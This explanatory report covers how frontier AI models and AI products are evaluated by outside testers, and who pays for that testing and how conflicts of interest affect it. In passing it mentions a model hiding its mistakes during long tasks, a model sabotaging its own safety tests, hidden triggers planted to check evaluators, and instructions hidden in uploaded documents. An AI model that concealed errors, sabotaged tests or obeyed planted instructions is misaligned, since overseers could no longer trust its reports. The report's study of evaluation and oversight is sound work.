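The most informative results are those that went against the tester's interest. OpenAI had no commercial reason to report that its own models invented more facts than Claude, and Anthropic had none to praise o3 for not flattering people. Criticism of a rival is weaker evidence on its own, but a rival has good reason to look hard for flaws, which a paid tester may not.

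The companies were polite in this exercise, and probably had to be. Each knew the other was about to publish a report on it, so either could expect an unfair review in return for a harsh one, even if the harsh one was fair. OpenAI said the aim was to understand general tendencies, not to rank the models. The tests also covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Such close competitors are unlikely to show each other unreleased models, let alone training data.

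### Academics and open challenges

Academics are usually the freest to publish but have the fewest resources. Stanford researchers built HELM, an open framework that other evaluators can use to run the same tests on many models. But many researchers who find a flaw in a commercial model don't report it, or tell only one developer, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). In 2024, campaigners asked AI companies for a safe harbor in an open letter, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

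Open challenges bring in many testers but test in less depth. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns trying to break models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A crowd that size will come up with attacks that six specialists wouldn't, but it won't discover that a monitoring system was off for a week, because the participants can't see that system.

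| Kind of tester | Expertise | Independence | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | High on dangerous abilities and deception, but few staff | No developer owns them; some share donors, friends or past projects with developers | From three days with a model to employee-like access | Depends on the contract; best for METR at Anthropic |
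| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, CAISI) | High, especially on hacking and weapons | No company funding, but political pressure | Often unreleased models, at the company's invitation | Good in the UK's case, within security limits |
| Consultancies (Accenture's Faculty) | Strong on procedure and business use; little public record on frontier risk | Weak where they also sell the model | Employee-like access promised | Terms still unsettled when announced |
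| Commercial testers (Gray Swan, Vals AI, Goodfire) | High on narrow questions | Need repeat customers | Ordinary queries up to model internals | Free with their own rankings, less so with custom work |
| Rival developers (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025) | Very high | Compete with the company tested | Public models only | Good, by mutual agreement |
| Academics and open challenges | Broad but uneven | Mostly strong | Mostly that of an ordinary customer | High, with some legal risk |

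### The researchers' letter

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

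An evaluator can meet these conditions and still take a company's money, as long as the fee is for the evaluation and doesn't depend on the result. Apollo, for one, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. The letter is much stricter about side business, because a company can reward a friendly evaluator with a consulting contract without mentioning the evaluation.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on the day the letter came out.

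### The Accenture dispute

Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion each in embedded evaluation over five years, or about $200 million each per year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues had estimated that their most demanding kind of audit would cost several million dollars a year, so the plan is much larger than anything the nonprofits do.

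Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a problem. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff and wide use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by Accenture's own developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture had the largest deployment of the tool by the time of the evaluation deal. It is hard to see how this relationship could fall outside "significant commercial business".

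The conflict could affect Faculty's findings even if Anthropic never threatened anyone. Suppose Faculty finds that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes during long office tasks. Accenture has consultants at client firms who recommended Claude for those tasks, and the clients will want to know what went wrong and who will pay to fix it. Faculty's managers could anticipate this and word the finding more gently.

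Anthropic says Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations. It is funding the work directly because the work is urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The deal isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, so Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

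Using several evaluators is the best of these answers. If METR and Faculty test the same safeguards and only METR finds a hole, readers will learn something about the quality of Faculty's testing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Claude one, so it has less reason to favour Anthropic over a rival than it first appears. But this makes the general problem worse, because a firm that earns money by installing both companies' models has a financial interest in such models being judged safe enough to install.

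Accenture's business expertise is relevant to whether Claude behaves well in an accounts department, but much less relevant to whether an unreleased model is sabotaging its own safety tests. Anthropic presented Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, but when it set out its tiers of access in October, METR was the only evaluator in the top one. On questions of catastrophic risk, then, Accenture hasn't so far displaced a more independent group.

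### The METR dispute

METR meets all the conditions in the letter as AFP reports them. It is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which it says it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its critics object to less direct ties.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the argument at greater length in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. By this account, METR's reviews help Anthropic do well, which makes METR's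 donors richer.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without having checked it, along with some replies. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes estimated the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares didn't literally go to it. A commenter answered that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

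The later links in the chain are weaker. METR's public list of supporters doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without listing their donors. It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. So the general complaint that some of METR's money comes from people who have also backed Anthropic seems fair, even if the route Bass describes is wrong. That doesn't mean any donor asked for anything. A foundation with billions in Anthropic shares would lose money if METR published something devastating about the company, but this would affect METR's work only if its staff knew about it, cared and let it influence them.

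Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence based on its own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

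METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. Disclosure is better than silence, and Gyges praises METR's candour. But a customer who reads that two of a report's contributors are close friends of people at Anthropic has no way of knowing how much to discount the report.

METR's record is some evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it said that Anthropic's argument lacked support, and in November it said that models Anthropic considered below its own warning threshold had plausibly crossed it. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either finding. But METR has also agreed every time that the overall risk was low, and nobody knows whether evaluators with no ties to Anthropic would have agreed if given the same access.

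There may also be a bias that rules about donors or friendships wouldn't catch. People at METR and Anthropic often come from the same circles and share a worry about losing control of AI. They may ask each other good questions about that risk and overlook others, such as what a model does to people's privacy. Some critics have even stronger fears. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from inside ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of the companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, a company can carry on until they do.

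In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity funded from their success, and a nonprofit called "Cleaner Futures" doing the inspections. Most people would want a different inspector. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that the investors have given their shares away and the staff have sold theirs, but argues that the structure and its legitimacy matter as well as people's intentions. The analogy leaves out that oil companies have been around long enough for universities, insurers and regulators to train their own experts, whereas in frontier AI there may be hardly anyone who has METR's skills and no connection to the companies being assessed. This shortage explains why companies use METR, but it doesn't make METR more independent.

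### AEF-1 and who checks the checkers

The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the tester's independence from the developer, the access it needs, and openness about how it did the work.

Shared minimum conditions for testing are most useful during negotiations. If one small nonprofit refuses a developer's offer of three days, the developer can find another that will accept, so each has a reason to take what it can get. The developer loses that option if all of them insist on the same conditions. This hasn't worked for testing time yet. OpenAI gave SecureBio and Apollo only a few days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of AEF-1's guideline of 20 business days.

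Evaluators wrote AEF-1, so they set the rules for themselves. Doctors and lawyers did the same when their professions were young, and nobody else in AI knows as much as evaluators do about what a good test requires. But the forum's conditions rule out the kind of conflict of interest that Accenture has and do less to address the kind that METR has. Bak-Coleman also objects to the overlap among members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce.

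A standard also needs someone to check that testers follow it. In other industries, accreditation bodies do this by inspecting laboratories and audit firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always perceive a loss of impartiality when a company pays its auditor, and that accreditors exist to make sure everyone follows the right rules. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before anything else, because clients currently have to judge testers by their LinkedIn profiles. Large companies mostly call one of a few recognised names.

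Nobody accredits the evaluators of frontier models in this way. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, wants to set standards for audits, and some governments are beginning to license testers. An accreditor would soon have to judge whether a tester's methods work, which is harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't figured out how to evaluate even the simplest forms of AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. For now, an accreditor could sensibly check whether a tester discloses its conflicts, protects secrets, keeps proper records and reports the limits of its results. This limited accreditation would still be useful to clients, as long as they didn't take it to mean that the tester's methods would catch problems.

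Liability is just as unsettled. If a model passes an outside evaluation and then causes harm, nobody knows how much of the blame falls on the evaluator, who might be sued for millions over a three-day test. Fathom says this uncertainty discourages firms from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for covering them.

### A small pool of people

METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, and the group has also agreed to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run while continuing its own research. If Google, Meta and the other signatories of the White House accord each wanted a team of six, METR would run out of people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned that a handful of entities shouldn't control the oversight, though only a handful could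 currently do it.

The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. A large accounting firm can replace an auditor whose sister works for the client. But a testing group of 25 people may have only two who understand a particular kind of training. If one of them used to share a house with the engineer who runs it, the group has to choose between that expert and someone less capable who doesn't know the engineer.

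People also move between companies, testers and the charities that fund testers. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members, previously worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds help support METR. Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI. In the other direction, Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo before joining OpenAI, which dismissed both in October.

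Some movement of staff between AI companies and testing organisations is good for testing. A former employee knows where a company keeps its embarrassing records and which answers to distrust, and a former tester who joins a company knows what outside testers will need. It becomes a problem when someone tests a company while hoping to work there, particularly if the company can pay several times their current salary.

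A cooling-off period would help with this. Evaluators might agree, for example, not to take a job for a year or two at any company they had assessed. But there are few frontier developers, so someone who assessed three of them would give up much of the job market, and a strict rule could deter the people testing organizations are short of. The Indian Express reports that companies also worry about embedded evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and one remedy under discussion is to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

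## Who pays the testers, and does it change what they report?

Developers, philanthropists, investors and governments all pay for outside testing of AI. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly to evaluate its models, says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Until there is one, it plans to work with evaluators under different funding arrangements, and it has discussed pilots that METR and other organisations would fund themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

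There seems to be no experiment on whether payment changes what AI testers report, but economists have run a good one on factory auditors in India.

### Where the money comes from now

Having the company pay testers directly is the simplest arrangement and probably the least trusted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

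FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, charges commercial developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies, according to its policy page *We are committed to transparency*. The objection to free work is fair, because a charity that tests Anthropic's models for free uses donations to cover a cost the company could easily meet. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, as Protos notes.

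METR relies on donations instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes risk assessments, evaluations of companies' monitoring and investigations of AI incidents. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, in November 2025 METR was seeking only about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026.

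Hiring may now limit METR more than money does. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the amount it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Philanthropy also has a financial link to the industry. Redwood Research, which took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of this money depends on AI companies going public. If so, the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. A fall could hurt even evaluators whose donors hold no AI shares, because groups that had lost their grants would ask those donors for money.

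Venture capital pays for some of the commercial testers. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, according to CNBC. Its investors will expect it to find many more customers. That could make its tests more accurate if the customers are, for example, banks that want a true ranking to choose between models, or less accurate if they are developers who want a flattering score for a model they are about to launch.

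Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so their testers don't lose fees when they write a harsh report. But the institutes still need developers to cooperate, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with them as voluntary.

Developers also pay in kind by letting testers use their models for free. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free use during the Hugging Face inquiry.

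### An experiment on factory auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. Until the experiment, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate from the state's pollution regulator, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

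*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when plants paid their own auditors. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random and changed four things for those plants over two years:

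- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 in the first year, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

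Late in the second year they also ran backchecks at some of the plants that had kept the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of readings at those plants as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. So for at least 52 of every 100 plants, auditors reported a reading within the limit when the plant was over it.

The auditors tended to report figures between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator.

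| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%, though auditors still skewed some figures, as the 39% in the table shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

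Average pollution at the reformed plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution and almost entirely among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

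Duflo and colleagues made all the changes as one package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could keep the extra money from a higher fee and not work more carefully, and plants paying into a central pool could still choose a lenient auditor if auditors weren't assigned at random. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole arrangement affects what auditors report, but much weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough.

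### Credit ratings and company accounts

Evidence from finance agrees with the Gujarat result, though it comes from comparisons rather than experiments. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Griffin and Tang studied a single credit rating agency. The staff who monitored existing ratings of complex bundles of debt judged them more accurately than the colleagues who had issued the ratings and were closer to the business side, and the gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests a cheap precaution for AI testers: keeping the people who negotiate with a developer apart from the people who write the conclusions. That would be easier at a large firm like Accenture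 than at a nonprofit with a few dozen staff.

The best-known case of an auditor selling other services to its client is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron. One scandal can't show how often this happens, but it led the United States in 2002 to restrict the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and to put auditors under an oversight body. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers didn't adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

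In 2008, rating agencies agreed to a narrower reform with New York's attorney general. They would take payment for their ratings up front, so an issuer could no longer refuse to pay for a rating it disliked. The issuer could still hire a different agency next time.

### What carries over to AI

The backchecks in Gujarat worked because a second team could visit the same chimney within days and compare measurements. Nobody can do that for the claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. Two honest teams may reach different answers, as Apollo and the UK institute did when they counted how often Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could make AI testing worse, because a red team that found an unusual flaw would look inaccurate if the second team missed it. The bonus would then favour testers who stick to standard tests.

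Other people can still check some of a tester's work. They can try a jailbreak the tester reports, and if the tester reports 300 clean trials, they can read a random sample of the transcripts to see whether they are clean.

Faults that a tester misses or keeps quiet about are hard to catch. A neutral body could check for this by planting a fault, such as a hidden trigger in a copy of a model or a missing week in a set of monitoring logs, and seeing which testers report it. The economist Rahman, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, has made a theoretical case for contracts of this kind, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A tester that passes has shown that it can find faults of that type and is willing to report them, though it may still miss types that nobody has thought to plant.

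The Gujarat auditors invented data, and nobody has shown that any frontier AI evaluator has done this. If payment biases AI testing, it more likely affects which questions testers ask and how gently they word the answers. Duflo and colleagues discuss work on accountants by Bazerman and colleagues, which suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Better incentives clearly reduced deliberate lying in Gujarat. They might do less to correct testers who sincerely interpret ambiguous evidence in a company's favor, and much of the evidence about frontier models is ambiguous.

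An audit's price is a useful clue to its quality in both fields. The Gujarat auditors charged well below the cost of the work, which was a sign that they weren't doing it properly. A customer can also compare the fee for an AI audit with what the work should cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lightest frontier audit would cost $300,000 or more, so a company that paid $20,000 for a "frontier safety audit" almost certainly got something much less thorough.

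### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

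Cost is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation with Accenture, four times the maximum this plan would ask of any company.

A fund like this removes the fear that one developer will stop paying after a harsh report, but the developers would still be paying collectively. If the fund's assessors criticised three of its five contributors in a year, all five might decide that it needs stricter rules about who qualifies as an assessor, or that the contribution is too high. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should bring the founding members together, which would give the companies a large say in the fund's design. A contribution fixed for several years would protect the assessors better than one the companies could reconsider every year.

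### Government money

Government-funded testers don't depend on money from the companies they test, and the UK institute's blunt reports on Mythos 5 are a good argument for this arrangement. But it gives ministers influence instead, and they can cut the testers' budget or decide that their country needs AI investment more than another embarrassing report.

Governments also struggle to compete for staff. People qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, according to Kahn. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests copying the nonprofit that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. An equivalent for AI could pay better than a government department and still fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would oversee their work, but developers could still pay the auditors.

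### Assignment by a neutral body

If a neutral body decides who tests whom, a tester gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. Licensing alone doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. The auditors in Gujarat held certificates that the regulator could withdraw, and 29% of readings were still false passes. A government that licenses AI testers but lets developers choose among them could have the same problem.

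An assigned tester may still hope for a job at the company, and developers could lobby the body that makes the assignments. Each newly assigned tester also has to learn how the company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where that takes a long time, such as financial auditing. Assignments that long also seem right for frontier AI, since METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks on site.

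The larger difficulty is a shortage of testers. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, but a neutral body for frontier AI would have a handful of groups to choose from, and fewer after excluding those with business or close friends at the developer.

### Insurers who demand audits

An insurer that will pay for the damage has a reason to want an accurate audit, which makes it a better customer for an auditor than the developer is. Industrial inspection in Germany began this way, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices.

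But an insurer only cares about losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million and a serious accident would do $10 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to look into the other $9.9 billion. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are much more systemic and global than the local accidents other insurers deal with, and think strong liability laws would have to come first. Insurers also compete for customers, so one might accept a light audit to win a large account.

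### Credits but no cash

AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, accepts model credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Kahn reports that by its launch in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the funding and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits.

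The rule means no developer can threaten AVERI's payroll, and because five companies offer it credits, losing one company's would do limited damage. AVERI also has less at stake than METR, since it mainly researches auditing and doesn't plan to sell audits. But credits can work much like cash. If a tester would have bought the model use anyway, $400,000 of free credits leaves it $400,000 to spend on salaries. Credits are most like a favour when the developer can choose who gets them. If developers had to give every qualified tester the same free access, testers wouldn't owe them anything for it.

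One AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards that auditors could check companies against, so it stands to gain if audits become common. Other donors work or used to work at frontier developers, and some may own shares in them.

### What money can't fix

All of these schemes leave testers dependent on developers for access. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, but the investigators admitted that the risk of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls. Even if a fund paid a tester's salaries for ten years, a developer could still give the tester only four days with a model and no staff interviews.

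A well-designed fund could weaken this dependence. If the fund assigned the testers, and the good ones agreed to work only through it, a developer couldn't replace a tester it rejected with a friendlier one, and the fund could make the rejection public. Developers could also sign multi-year access agreements that they couldn't end because of a tester's findings. But unless a law required developers to let testers in, they could still leave the fund or refuse to sign.

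## What do certificates for ordinary AI products prove?

Firms that sell ordinary AI products find it harder to refuse outside examiners than frontier developers do, because customers often ask for a certificate or an audit report before they sign a contract. Most of these documents cover how the firm works more than what its product does.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments and medicines, and a vendor has built one on a frontier developer's model. The hospital's main worry is an ordinary mistake, such as the chatbot telling a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee, when the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The vendor's salesperson sends the hospital four documents.

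### Four documents about one chatbot

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the vendor manages AI. ISO describes the standard as requirements for running and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. According to NSF, an American certifier, its clauses cover areas such as leadership, planning and risk assessment, and an annex lists controls on subjects such as bias and data governance. ISO leaves certification to firms like NSF, and its companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets out how competent and consistent those firms must be. The audit usually takes days, and the certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

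The hospital learns from this that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risk and that the vendor has a procedure for assessing harms such as bad medical advice. It doesn't learn how often the chatbot gives bad advice. A vendor could assess the warfarin problem, decide that a disclaimer is enough, write that down and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, and the vendor can leave out controls from the annex with a justification. The hospital should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls, called a statement of applicability.

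An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. The report covers a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other subjects such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The hospital can find out, for example, whether the vendor cuts off access for staff who leave. A full Type 2 report also lists the accountants' tests and any failures, so it is much more informative than a one-page certificate.

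But the accountants don't check whether the chatbot's medical answers are right. They may also exclude subcontractors, so if patients' messages go to the company that runs the underlying model, the hospital probably needs that company's report too.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, does involve attacking the product. It was created by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that donated to AVERI. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched that July with $15 million and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. One of its founders is the METR board member Rajiv Dattani. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification puts a system through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, and that the AI voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance based on it. AIUC then repeats the tests every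 quarter, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The standard's backers want customers like this hospital. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists healthcare among the fields the standard suits best.

The 5,000 simulations have to cover data leaks, misuse of tools and many other problems, so each problem gets only some of them. Suppose 200 involve questions about medicines, and the chatbot handles all 200 safely. By the rule of three, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such questions is below about 1.5%. If patients ask 2,000 such questions a month, up to about 30 of the answers could still be dangerous.

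Some people worry that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, although accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. Its founders reply that the insurance should give AIUC a reason to test carefully, since it could lose money on claims against agents it had wrongly certified. This is a good answer where AIUC bears the losses itself. But PowerToFly says the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, and how much of a claim would fall on AIUC depends on the policy. The policy may also exclude medical harm, so the hospital should read it before relying on it.

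The fourth document is a red-team report from a security firm. A few specialists typically spend a week or two attacking the chatbot, then write up what worked, how serious it was and how to fix it. They might persuade it to reveal another patient's appointment, or hide instructions in a document that a patient uploads. The vendor pays for the work and sets its scope, and it often shows customers only a summary. The hospital should ask for the full report and for evidence that the firm retested the fixes. Even the full report covers what an attacker could do, not how well the chatbot serves ordinary patients like the one with the sore knee.

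| Document | What the examiner looks at | What the hospital learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, roles and records | The vendor has a working process for managing AI risk | How the chatbot behaves |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Security controls over several months | How well the vendor protects patients' messages | Whether the answers are right, and perhaps what subcontractors do |
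| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent under simulated attack, plus the vendor's evidence | The agent met a set standard against known kinds of attack | How often it fails on this hospital's questions |
| Red-team report | The product, for a week or two | Specific weaknesses in one version | What goes wrong when nobody is attacking |

The vendor probably earned all four before anyone connected the chatbot to this hospital's records. The hospital has to do its own second-party testing to find out about the warfarin question. Its pharmacists could put 500 past patient questions to the chatbot and mark the answers. If they found no dangerous answers, the hospital could be 95% confident that the chatbot would answer fewer than about 0.6% of similar questions dangerously. The test would take the pharmacists a few days, and the hospital would learn more about its main worry from it than from the four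 documents together.

### HireVue and pymetrics

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are too new to have much of a track record, but outside audits of hiring software have been published since about 2020.

HireVue's software scored job candidates on qualities such as adaptability, based on their recorded interview answers and how they played psychometric games. In spring 2020 the company had O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, audit one use of the software. In that use, employers interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked, and had a person review the rest.

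In a January press release, HireVue (2021) quoted its auditors, ORCAA, as saying that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and called the case they had examined representative. But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) had called that case "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The auditors hadn't looked at the custom assessments that HireVue designed for individual employers. They had also taken HireVue's word on which fixes it had made and, because cybersecurity wasn't their expertise, on its SOC 2 report.

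The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms, said that turning the analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field. HireVue replied that it had published the report, that its press release specified the scope, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. This reply is fair but incomplete. ORCAA had also encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so a good result may be worth more than one on an easy case. But HireVue chose the word "representative" after its auditors had warned against it, which is close to audit-washing.

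The audit also rested on less evidence than the quotation suggests. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA worked from documents and interviews and didn't analyse HireVue's data or models itself. HireVue says it didn't limit the auditors' access.

The audit did lead to changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The software was setting aside very short answers, such as "I don't know", and minority candidates had given more of them. HireVue started scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap. I'm not sure this helped the candidates, since a person might have scored a short answer higher than the software did.

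The same summer, researchers at Northeastern University audited HireVue's competitor pymetrics, investigating a narrower question much more thoroughly. Pymetrics said that its models complied with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening stage, the impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%), which just satisfies the rule. A lower ratio is a warning sign.

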